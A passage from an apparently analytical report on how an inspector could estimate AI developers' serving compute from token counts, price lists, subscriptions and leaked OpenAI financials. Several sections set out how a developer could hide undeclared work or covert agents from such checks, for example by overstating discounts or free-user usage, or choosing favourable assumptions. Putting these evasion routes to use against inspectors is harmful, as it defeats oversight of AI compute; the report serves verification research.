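Google's models may also take more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses the size of OpenAI's models from their prices. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, while GPT-5.4 mini costs about the same. Epoch AI assumes that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's price is close to cost. Under those assumptions, GPT-5.5 takes nearly four times as much computing per token as Kimi, and GPT-5.4 mini takes about half as much. If all of Google's traffic ran on a model that took as much computing per token as GPT-5.5, Google would need about 230,000 H100e with the shortest requests and 640,000 with the longest.

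Generating video, images and music also uses chips, but Pichai doesn't explain whether or how the token totals count them. Users had made over 230 million videos with Google's Veo 3 by October 2025 and more than 50 billion images with its Nano Banana models by May 2026. Epoch AI says it has no clear rule for whether such models belong in its estimate for DeepMind.

Epoch AI counts the capacity available to DeepMind without estimating how busy it is, so the count includes chips that are idle at any given moment. If the chips that serve users do useful work half the time, every figure in the table doubles. With the longest requests and the model that takes the most computing per token, Google would then need nearly 1.3 million H100e, or four fifths of the median estimate of DeepMind's capacity. Google is very unlikely to answer search queries this way, but the token totals alone can't rule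 it out. A developer that wanted to account for a large fleet could choose its assumptions from this range, and an inspector with only the totals would struggle to dispute them.

### How solid is DeepMind's share?

The 1.58 million figure comes from a chain of estimates. Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025, about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips. It estimates that about 3.4 million H100e of these were running. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers such as Anthropic and also runs Gemini for businesses. She didn't make clear whether she meant half of the electrical power, money or computing capacity.

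Epoch AI then assigns DeepMind 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the rest:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 90% interval for the result is 32% to 67%. Epoch AI writes that the two shares behind it required "significant guesswork". DeepMind's share of the Cloud half could be from 20% to 61%, and its share of the other half from 40% to 81%. Google's advertising and recommendation systems also run on the non-Cloud half, and their work is hard to separate from DeepMind's. The SemiAnalysis figure for training fits poorly with the finance chief's statement. If both are right, training and consumer Gemini could together use all of the non-Cloud half, leaving nothing for advertising.

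Changing one assumption can move the estimate of Google's running fleet by more than the compute needed for all of Google's text traffic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) assumed a three-month delay between buying chips and running them, and put the running fleet at around 4 million H100e. The September estimate, which allows for a range of delays, is about 600,000 H100e lower. That difference is about ten times the 60,000 H100e in the first row of the table.

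By the same calculation, covert agents that processed as many tokens as all of Google's products combined would need only another 60,000 H100e. The interval for DeepMind's chips is 1.54 million H100e wide, so an outsider couldn't detect the agents by subtraction.

### A shortage despite the apparent surplus

Google says it is short of computing capacity, though it should have plenty to spare if serving takes only 4% of DeepMind's chips. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the company was still short of supply. In October, he said in Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai* (2026) that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model, had processed almost 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, and that the company lacked the capacity to serve it freely.

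That is about 96 million tokens per second. At the rate in the first row of the table, serving them would take 27 racks, or about 5,000 H100e, which is a very small share of the computing available to a company with millions of chips. So probably Argon needs far more computing per token than Kimi K2.6, its users send much longer requests, or Google has committed most of its chips to other work. Pichai also said that the Cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that more computing could go to developing frontier models, which is some evidence for the last explanation.

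An inspector could reasonably ask why a developer turns customers away when its sales account for so few of its chips. Google probably does so because it gives research priority, but a developer that diverted compute could give the same explanation.

### Comparing growth instead

Comparing how fast tokens and chips grow avoids some of these unknowns. According to Pichai, Google's monthly tokens grew more than twentyfold in the year to October 2025. He also said that the cost of serving a unit of Gemini's output fell by 78% over 2025, thanks to better models, greater efficiency and higher utilisation. If the unit is a token and the saving came from using fewer chips per token, serving needed about 4.4 times as much computing at the end of the year as at the start (20 × 0.22). Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's compute grew 3.8-fold over 2025, from 420,000 to 1.58 million H100e.

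The two growth rates are close, although the estimate of 420,000 has an interval of 214,000 to 775,000 and the periods don't quite match. This comparison doesn't require knowing the size of Google's models or the length of its requests, as long as Google's figure for unit cost reflects any changes in them. But it can reveal only a change in how a developer uses its chips. If a tenth of the fleet did undeclared work at both the start and the end of the year, both growth rates would be the same as if none of it had.

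Google's throughputs, like DeepSeek's, go out of date quickly. An inspector who applied the January 2025 figure that December would have overestimated the chips needed for serving by a factor of 4.5. Serving costs have kept falling since. Pichai reported in April 2026 that the cost of the main AI responses in Search had fallen more than 30% since they moved to Gemini 3, and in July that responses in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, were cheaper than at any time since launch.

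### Which facts would narrow the range most

If a developer publishes a single count that combines input and output tokens, as Google very likely does, knowing the model's size would help the inspector most. Epoch AI's guesses from prices put a large commercial model at about seven times the size of a small one. The inspector would need to know both the number of active weights, which determines most of the arithmetic, and the total number of weights, which the chips have to read from memory. The size of the stored keys and values per token also matters, particularly for long requests.

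Request length has the next largest effect, changing Google's figure nearly threefold. It would have the largest effect for a developer that published only its output token count, changing that developer's figure fortyfold.

Caching some of the input could cut the estimate substantially. In Epoch AI's standard request, prefill accounts for 1 ms of the 1.5 ms of arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the input is cached for heavy users at Apple. At that share, the arithmetic would fall by about half. The number of racks would fall by less, because decode would still read as much from memory.

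The split between input and output matters least if the inspector knows how long the requests are. By Epoch AI's figures, an output token takes two to four times as much arithmetic as an input token. Counting only arithmetic, an even split would therefore require 1.5 to 2 times as many racks as the 8-to-1 split in the first row.

Google could get all four facts from its serving logs, but it would have to report them separately for each model. A company-wide average would not accurately describe either AI Overviews, which probably run on a small model with short inputs, or a customer's coding agent, which may send very long inputs to the largest model.

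## Price lists and subscriptions: how many tokens a dollar of revenue stands for

An inspector who has a developer's revenue but no token count must estimate the count by dividing the revenue by a realised price. The obvious starting point is the developer's price list, but OpenAI and Anthropic each list several rates for the same model, depending on the kind of token and how soon the customer needs the answer. A dollar of revenue can therefore stand for very different numbers of tokens, even when all the revenue comes from one model.

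### What the lists charge for

The table gives standard prices per million tokens in November 2026, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The Terra and Luna prices come from a slightly older version of *Flagship models*.

| Model | Fresh input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
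| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (short prompts) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |

Output costs five times as much as fresh input in every row. Cached input, which the developer has already processed and stored, costs between 2.5% and 10% of the fresh price. Both companies also charge customers to put text into the cache, at 1.25 times the input price for short storage (five minutes at Anthropic, 30 minutes at OpenAI). For longer storage, Anthropic charges twice the input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 2.5 times the input price for 12 hours.

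OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for batch jobs, which they process when convenient. OpenAI also discounts background requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to finish them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. Both companies charge double for fast mode, which OpenAI called priority processing until July 2026. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's even faster Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate on its newest models, rising to six times in March 2027.

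Long prompts may cost more per token. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed long-context prices at double the usual rate for input and 1.5 times for output. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, these prices applied to the whole request once the prompt passed 272,000 tokens. The November list has no such prices, so OpenAI may have dropped the surcharge. Anthropic charges standard rates on its recent models for prompts of up to a million tokens, except on Haiku 5.5, where every rate is five times higher once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

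Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case with high-volume customers. OpenAI's rate card for ChatGPT Enterprise refers customers to their own agreements for any discount. Neither company publishes the size of these discounts, so the 30% in the example below is an assumption.

### A billion dollars of Opus 5.5

Suppose Anthropic earned $1 billion through its API from Claude Opus 5.5 alone, and that each request had 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At list price with no caching, a request costs 3.2 cents for input and 2 cents for output:

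$1 billion ÷ $0.052 = 19.2 billion requests

19.2 billion × 9,000 = 173 trillion tokens

If 80% of the input is cached, customers pay the full input price for only 1,600 tokens, and the request costs 2.77 cents. The table applies each discount separately and then all together, because Anthropic lets customers combine caching with batch rates.

| Assumption | Cost per request | Tokens (trillions) | Realised price per million |
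|---|---|---|---|
| List price, no caching | 5.20 cents | 173 | $5.78 |
| 30% enterprise discount | 3.64 cents | 247 | $4.04 |
| 80% of input cached | 2.77 cents | 325 | $3.08 |
| Batch rates | 2.60 cents | 346 | $2.89 |
| All three | 0.97 cents | 929 | $1.08 |

The same $1 billion of revenue could stand for 173 trillion tokens or more than five times as many. With the longer requests typical of coding agents, 25,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the range is wider, from 217 trillion to 1.7 quadrillion. Few developers would sell everything at the lowest price, because many customers need answers immediately. Some customers also pay more than list price. If every customer paid for fast mode, $1 billion would buy only 87 trillion tokens.

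The caching rows leave out the charge for storing text. If customers stored all their fresh input for five minutes, the 325 trillion would fall to 307 trillion.

### Why the chip estimate moves less

Caching lowers the price because it saves the developer most of the prefill work. In Epoch AI's calculation, caching 80% of the input for a request of this size to Kimi K2.6 cuts the time spent on arithmetic from about 1.5 milliseconds to 0.7.

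Suppose that Opus 5.5 divides its work in the same way. With caching, $1 billion pays for 88% more requests, but each needs less than half the arithmetic, so the total arithmetic falls by roughly a tenth. Each request still needs the same amount of reading from memory in decode, so the total reading rises by 88%. An inspector who ignored caching would therefore be nearly right about the number of chips if arithmetic limited the service, but would need to raise the estimate by up to 88% if reading from memory limited it.

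A batch token takes about as much chip time as any other, but the developer can choose when to process it. DeepSeek took nodes out of service at night because its users needed fewer of them. A developer that ran batch jobs on such nodes could serve the extra tokens without buying more chips.

A negotiated discount doesn't reduce the chip time needed to serve a token. If Anthropic takes 30% off the bill, each dollar pays for 43% more tokens, and serving them takes 43% more chips. Negotiated discounts therefore have the most direct effect on the chip estimate, and they are also the discounts whose size outsiders know least about.

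### The same $300 spent on different models

Most developers sell several models, and revenue reports rarely separate them. Epoch AI showed how much this matters when it converted the $300 a day that some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend on tokens. It assumed requests of 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, with 80% of the input cached. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million tokens for fresh input, 50 cents for cached input and $25 for output:

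5,000 × $5 per million = 2.5 cents

20,000 × $0.50 per million = 1 cent

1,000 × $25 per million = 2.5 cents

At 6 cents a request, $300 buys 5,000 requests, or 5 million output tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, the same $300 buys 25 million. The $300 is a spending limit, so neither figure measures how many tokens the engineers used.

The choice of model matters even more within Anthropic's current price list. For the same kind of request, $300 buys 3.6 million output tokens from Fable 5.2, 6.8 million from Opus 5.5 and 250 million from Haiku 5.5. An inspector who knew only that a customer had spent $300 with Anthropic could be wrong about the number of tokens by a factor of about 70.

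The error in chips is probably smaller than the error in tokens here too, since expensive models tend to be large and take more computing per token. If Opus 4.7 had the 50% margin that Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's models, and Kimi K2.6 sold at close to cost, $300 of revenue would cover $150 of chip time on Opus and nearly $300 on Kimi. That is about a twofold difference in chip time, compared with a fivefold difference in tokens. The result depends on guessed margins, and an inspector would need such a guess for every model on the list.

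### Subscriptions

A subscriber pays the same amount every month, however many tokens they use. Suppose 100 people subscribe at $20 a month. Ninety of them make 50 requests each and ten run coding agents that make 5,000 each, for a total of 54,500. If ten of the light users start running agents as well, the total rises to 104,000. The developer needs nearly twice as many chips for these customers and still earns $2,000 a month.

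Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many tokens its subscribers use. The nearest evidence is about employees of large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Meta uses about a million output tokens per employee per day, which amounts to 1,000 agent requests. Those requests would cost $44 at Opus 5.5's list prices with 80% of the input cached, so a subscriber who used as much would use more than $20 worth of tokens within half a day. Meta's staff are probably much heavier users than ordinary subscribers, and they may not have used models this expensive.

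Usage limits stop subscribers from using much more than they pay for, but the published plans describe the limits only in relative terms. ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, a third-party tracker's copy of the plans from August 2026, lists Pro at $20 a month and Max from $100, with 5 or 20 times as much use as Pro. If Anthropic told an inspector the Pro allowance in tokens, multiplying it by the number of Pro subscribers would give a maximum for their total use. Actual use could be far lower, because many people never reach their limit.

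The allowances also vary with the time of day and the mode used. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has cut its quotas at peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at other times. OpenAI limits use over five hours and over a week, and subscribers in fast mode use up their allowance 2.5 times as quickly. Fast mode only doubles the price for customers who pay by the token, so an inspector couldn't use the API's multipliers to work out how quickly subscribers use up their allowances.

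Subscription prices don't follow API prices either. Outlook Business reported that when OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in August 2026, it left the prices of its Plus, Pro and Business plans unchanged. The use included in these plans also stayed the same, according to OpenAI's rate card. An inspector who divided subscription revenue by the API price would have concluded that subscribers had suddenly begun using about a third more tokens. New models can also change how many tokens subscribers use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the company's November models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, which lets subscribers do more within their limits. Revenue doesn't show whether they then use fewer tokens or take on more work.

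Revenue tracks use more closely for large businesses. ChangeRadar lists Anthropic's Enterprise plan at $20 per seat plus use at API rates, and OpenAI bills some Enterprise customers by the token. Even so, the same tokens can bring in less revenue than they would through the API. OpenAI doesn't charge for storing text in the cache in its coding tool, Codex. It also doesn't charge for the automatic safety reviews that Codex runs for customers signed in through ChatGPT, although these take chip time. An inspector would therefore want revenue from flat subscriptions, seat fees and metered use reported separately.

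### How fast prices have fallen

In October 2025, Anthropic listed batch prices that imply standard prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1, its most expensive model at the time. Opus 5.5 cost 73% less in November 2026. Over the same 13 months, prices fell 33% for Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and 90% for short prompts to its small Haiku models.

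OpenAI's smaller models became cheaper even faster. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the prices OpenAI announced in June 2026 for three sizes of GPT-5.6. The smallest, Luna, cost $1 for input and $6 for output. By November its successor cost 10 cents and 50 cents, about 90% less. Prices for the two larger sizes, Terra and Sol, fell by 60% for input and 67% for output.

Prices for the most capable models went up over the same period. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-5, the flagship of August 2025, at $1.25 for input and $10 for output, while GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. OpenAI and Anthropic each cut the price of their top model by a fifth in November, as Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* and Infostart's *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026) report. If customers move to newer and larger models, the average price they pay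 may rise even while every existing model gets cheaper. An inspector therefore can't estimate this year's realised price by reducing last year's by a standard percentage.

The price of cached input has fallen faster than that of fresh input. Cached input cost half as much as fresh input on GPT-4o, a quarter as much on GPT-4.1 and a tenth as much on GPT-5. It costs a twentieth as much on GPT-6.2 Sol and a fortieth as much on Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists fresh input at $5, output at $25 and cached input at 50 cents for Opus 5. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest Opus model, fresh input and output cost 20% less and cached input costs 60% less. These cuts lowered the total price of the coding-agent request in the Apple example by 27%, so an inspector who applied the 20% cut to all of an agent company's spending would underestimate its tokens.

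Anthropic's models since Claude 4.7 split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones, so Sonnet's price per unit of text fell by only about 13% over the 13 months. The smaller tokens don't distort an estimate of the number of chips, as long as the inspector uses a throughput measured in the same kind of token.

### Matching the price to the month

The GPT-5.6 Sol price cut took effect on 21 August 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The price per million tokens fell from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output. For requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens with no caching, $1 billion of revenue stood for 129 trillion tokens before the cut and 173 trillion after it. The model hadn't changed, so each token presumably took as much chip time as before, and so each dollar of revenue required about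 a third more chip time.

An inspector who used July's price for September's revenue would therefore underestimate the serving fleet by about a quarter and might suspect the developer of hiding the rest. For August's revenue, or any quarterly or annual figure that included August, the inspector would need both prices, weighted by how much customers bought before and after the cut.

Announced dates are an unreliable guide to when a price ends. OpenAI first guaranteed the lower price for Sol until at least 21 November, then extended it to 30 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) set a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output, due to rise by half after 31 August. An inspector would need to confirm from invoices when each price changed.

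### Who knows the realised price

If an inspector had revenue and token counts for each model and month, split into fresh input, cached input and output, they would know how many tokens the developer sold through the API and would not need the assumptions behind the fivefold range for Opus 5.5. They would still have to estimate how many chips those tokens required, and the counts would not include tokens used by free users and the developer's own staff.

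The developer already has these records because it needs them for billing. When customers buy Anthropic's own service through Amazon or Microsoft, Anthropic values their tokens at standard rates, subtracts any negotiated discount and converts the result into billing units worth one cent each. It reports only the number of units to the cloud company, whose bill shows a single line. An inspector with that bill would know what the customer paid, but not the discount, the model or the number of tokens. The customer can see more detail in Anthropic's console. When the cloud company runs the service itself, as Amazon does with Bedrock, it sends the invoices and would have to supply the records.

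The inspector would also need to check the developer's figures, because a developer hiding undeclared work would benefit from understating its realised price. Suppose it sells at list price and needs 10,000 chips to serve its API customers. By claiming an average discount of 30%, it could make the same revenue appear to require about 14,300 chips and use the extra 4,300 for undeclared work. The inspector could best test the claim against the invoices and usage records of the largest customers, who are the most likely to have negotiated a discount.

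## OpenAI: free users, models hosted by Microsoft, and financial figures that disagree

An outsider who knew how much of OpenAI's cloud bill goes to inference could convert that amount directly into a number of chips. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, but leaks and press reports have made many of its figures public. For 2024, the highest figure for inference spending is about twice the lowest, and the figures for 2025 also disagree.

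### What inference cost in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a forecast. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for other research computing, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for other research computing.

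Audited figures came out later, through a leak to the technology writer Ed Zitron. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the main lines of the accounts, which the Financial Times had independently verified. Cost of revenue was $2.65 billion in 2024, on revenue of $3.7 billion, and $7.5 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion. Research and development cost $7.81 billion and $19.18 billion in those years, but those totals presumably include salaries as well as chips. The audit makes the totals trustworthy, but cost of revenue isn't necessarily the same as the cost of inference.

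*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) starts instead from a press report that OpenAI's gross margin in 2025 was 33%. At that margin, inference would have cost $8.8 billion, the other 67% of revenue. Sacra, a site that collects data for investors, gives $8.4 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues' article focuses on the four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model. They estimate revenue of $6 billion and inference costs of $4 billion for this period. They calculated the costs by assuming that inference costs rose and fell with revenue during the year, then adding $0.2 billion for other equipment. The ratio of costs to revenue therefore comes almost entirely from the 33% margin and isn't separate evidence about what inference cost.

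The highest figures, which are unaudited, come from an earlier leak. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* gives OpenAI's quarterly spending on inference at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which totaled $3.77 billion in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter before publishing, and Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment to the newspaper.

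The table converts the 2025 figures into chips at $2 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI's estimates support that price. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion, and its fleet grew from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during the year. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, that works out to $2.07 per H100e-hour.

| Figure | Status | 2024 | 2025 | Average H100e in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
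| Inference, from investor documents (Epoch AI) | Leaked, partly forecast | $1.8 billion | | |
| Cost of revenue (Zitron) | Audited, leaked | $2.65 billion | $7.5 billion | 430,000 |
| Inference (Sacra) | Unaudited, from an investor-data site | | $8.4 billion | 480,000 |
| Inference, from the 33% margin (Sevilla and colleagues) | Estimated | | $8.8 billion | 500,000 |
| Inference at Azure (Zitron) | Leaked, unaudited | $3.77 billion | $8.67 billion (nine months) | 660,000 (nine months) |

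### The fleet these chips belong to

Estimates of OpenAI's total capacity agree better, at least for the end of 2025. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing for a delay before installation. This gives about 890 H100e per megawatt and a fleet of 1.74 million H100e. An estimate based on the $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives 1.64 million, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

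The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because the spending method has to turn annual totals into a rate at the year's end. But OpenAI didn't make clear whether its gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or also cooling and other building use. If they cover both, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance, the fleet at the end of 2025 was just over 1 million H100e.

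At $2 an hour, $16.3 billion pays for an average of 930,000 H100e over 2025. The middle rows of the table account for 430,000 to 500,000 of these, which leaves about the same number for research, hence the rough half-and-half split. The Azure figures don't fit this split.

### Why the Azure bills exceed the audited costs

OpenAI's inference on Azure cost $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The audited accounts list a cost of revenue of only $7.5 billion for the whole year, across all suppliers. If Azure inference cost as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total was $12.3 billion. That would have left only $4 billion of the reported cloud spending for research, less than OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

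The audited accounts also show how OpenAI classified what it paid Microsoft in 2025:

| Accounting line | Charged by Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion |
| Research and development | $10.59 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion |

Both leaks can be right if some of the inference was for research. At least $2 billion of the nine-month inference bill would then have to fall under research and development, even if everything Microsoft charged outside that category was for inference (8.67 − 6.05 − 0.53 − 0.04 = 2.05). With the last quarter included, the figure would be about $5.7 billion. This is plausible, because researchers run models to generate training data, train them on practice tasks and test new versions. Microsoft would meter all of this as inference, while OpenAI's accountants would classify it by purpose.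 Alternatively, the Azure documents may record prices before discounts or credits. Neither company has confirmed either explanation.

An earlier press report supports using the audited figures as the measure of serving. The Information put cost of revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.5 billion on revenue of $4.3 billion, or 58 cents per dollar. Subtracting these from the audited totals leaves a cost of $5 billion on revenue of $8.8 billion for the second half, or 57 cents per dollar. Zitron could not reconcile the $2.5 billion with the $5.02 billion that Azure charged for inference over the same six months, but the two figures don't need to match if they measure different things.

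Spending on covert agents would be part of the same gap, because it would add to the cloud company's inference bill but not to the cost of serving customers. An inspector with both sets of figures for 2025 would find up to $5.7 billion of inference outside the cost of revenue, enough to rent 325,000 H100e for the year. Research probably explains this spending, but someone would have to check the job records to be sure.

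### Which accounting line pays for free users

Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, writes that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million pay. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. That leaves roughly $4 billion for free users. PitchBook, in *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), estimates that the free tier cost only $2.9 billion.

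Sources disagree about where OpenAI books the cost of inference for free users. Sevilla and colleagues place it in sales and marketing, based on two reports in The Information. The first put sales and marketing at $300 million for 2024. The second put it at $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described this as nearly double the total for 2024, which implies about $1 billion for 2024. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that only the second report's figures included free users' inference. The audited accounts list $1.11 billion for 2024, which agrees with the second report but doesn't show whether free users' inference is included.

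The Information later reported the opposite, that OpenAI counts free users' inference in its cost of revenue by default (Palazzolo and Weinberg, *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin; Comparing GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos*, quoted in Obsolete).

Microsoft's charges support this second account. Only $0.53 billion of them fell under sales and marketing, so if that line included $4 billion for free users, other cloud companies must have charged about $3.5 billion of it. But Microsoft's charges total $17.2 billion, already more than the $16.3 billion reported for all cloud spending. Some of the charges may not have been for chips, because OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, or $2.6 billion. Subtracting that still leaves only $1.7 billion for all other cloud companies, less than the $3.5 billion needed.

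But OpenAI's cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, looks too small to include inference for all users, which totaled $8.4 billion to $8.8 billion. Sevilla and colleagues also note that accounting rules would normally put Microsoft's 20% share of revenue in the cost of revenue. If OpenAI did so, that left only $4.9 billion for inference, close to the $4.5 billion it reportedly spent on paying users. Perhaps OpenAI splits the cost of free users between expense lines, or perhaps one of the press figures is wrong.

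The same uncertainty explains why OpenAI appears to have several profit margins for one year. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates a gross margin of 43% from the audited accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an "adjusted" margin of 33%. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports a "compute margin", which excludes free users, of about 70% in October 2025.

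### How far apart revenue and user numbers are

If an inspector took the 70% margin and applied it to the year's revenue, serving would appear to cost 30 cents per dollar:

$13.07 billion × 30% ÷ $17,520 = 224,000 H100e

This is less than half of the 480,000 to 500,000 H100e that total inference costs imply, because it ignores 850 million people.

Starting from users has the opposite problem. Spread over 50 million subscribers, the $4.5 billion for paying users comes to $90 each. If all 900 million users cost as much, OpenAI's inference bill would have been $81 billion:

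900 million × $90 ÷ $17,520 = 4.6 million H100e

That is 20 times the estimate from revenue and about five times OpenAI's average fleet in 2025, so free users must use far less than subscribers. At $4 billion for 850 million people, a free user costs about $4.70 a year. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the $4.5 billion also covers businesses that buy tokens through the API.

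Neither route works without separate usage figures for free and paying users. Only OpenAI has those figures, and it has no invoices to support the ones for free users. If it overstated free use by a tenth, it could account for about 23,000 H100e that free users did not use, and an inspector could not detect this from its revenue. The inspector would need a sample of the server logs, or at least a way to confirm that the free accounts belong to real people.

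### Under a dollar per million tokens

OpenAI claims to have cut the cost of inference to under $1 per million tokens, partly by running large volumes of it on cheaper hardware than it uses to train its most advanced models, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. If the $7.5 billion cost of revenue all went on inference at that rate, OpenAI's models processed at least 7.5 quadrillion tokens in 2025.

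The figure commonly quoted for OpenAI's API in late 2025 was 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 3.2 quadrillion a year. That would leave 4.3 quadrillion or more for ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products. Divided among 900 million users, this is about 13,000 tokens per person per day, or one and a half requests of the size used for Google (8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out). Real use could easily be that high, so the claim is believable.

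The claim is also very easy to satisfy. DeepSeek's chips cost 11 cents per million tokens on the day for which it published data, which is also under $1. At that cost, $7.5 billion would have bought 67 quadrillion tokens, more than four times as many as Google was processing per year in October 2025. OpenAI probably processed far fewer tokens than that, but the claim doesn't rule out 67 quadrillion.

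The total could also be below 7.5 quadrillion tokens for two reasons. The $1 may be the cost at the end of the year, after costs had fallen, in which case the average token in 2025 cost more. And if the $7.5 billion includes Microsoft's 20% share of revenue, only $4.9 billion was spent on inference, so the minimum is 4.9 quadrillion tokens.

A maximum cost per token is more useful when the developer also publishes how many tokens it processes. At no more than $1 per million, the API's 3.2 quadrillion tokens would have cost at most $3.2 billion to process, enough to rent about 180,000 H100e. An inspector could then reject a claim by OpenAI that its API kept 300,000 H100e busy. If OpenAI also published ChatGPT's token count, the inspector could calculate an upper limit on the compute used for all of its serving.

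### Models that run on Microsoft's chips

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure and uses them in its own products, such as the Copilot assistants. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from these products and paid nothing for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Microsoft used to run the models may have equalled up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. At the end of 2025, that would have been up to 435,000 H100e, probably on top of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI disclosed.

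The leaked Azure documents list $494 million that Microsoft received in 2024 as its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, and $455 million in the first half of 2025. From these payments, Zitron inferred that OpenAI's revenue was at least $2.5 billion in 2024 and $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, far below the figures in press reports. The audited accounts have since confirmed revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024. The blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due* criticises Zitron for continuing to claim that other reporting had inflated OpenAI's sales.

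The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* offers an explanation. Microsoft also owed OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Azure's OpenAI service and the Bing search engine, and the leaked payments are what remained after subtracting this. If so, the shortfall reveals Microsoft's sales:

2024: (20% × $3.7 billion − $0.494 billion) ÷ 20% = $1.2 billion

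first half of 2025: (20% × $4.3 billion − $0.455 billion) ÷ 20% = $2.0 billion

So by early 2025, Microsoft's sales may have been nearly half as large as OpenAI's revenue. If Microsoft's costs per dollar of sales were similar to OpenAI's for paying users, serving its customers would have taken about 13% as much computing as OpenAI's whole fleet, which is below Epoch AI's upper limit of 25%.

When a customer spent $100 on OpenAI's models at Azure, OpenAI booked $20 and used none of its own chips. Applying a serving cost of 57 cents per dollar of revenue to that $20 would wrongly assign $11.40 of chip time to OpenAI's fleet. On the figures above, such payments made up about 9% of OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2025, so the error would have been about 40,000 H100e at the year's average scale. Counting all tokens processed by OpenAI's models would cause a much larger error, because it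 would assign all of Microsoft's serving of those models to OpenAI.

This arrangement ended in April 2026, when the companies renegotiated their deal. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models. Palazzolo and Weinberg reported that Azure also lost its exclusive right to sell the models. Tokens that Microsoft's customers buy no longer add to OpenAI's revenue, but they would still appear in any count of the tokens OpenAI's models process. Comparing OpenAI's revenue before and after April would therefore show a small drop unrelated to its own chips.

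OpenAI may have little control over the chips that Microsoft uses in this way. Epoch AI makes this point about research, but limited control would also make the chips hard to use for secret agents. The inspector's simplest option would be to exclude these chips from the fleet and ask Microsoft how many tokens they processed, so as to exclude those tokens too.

### A $70 billion run rate and a $10 billion quarter

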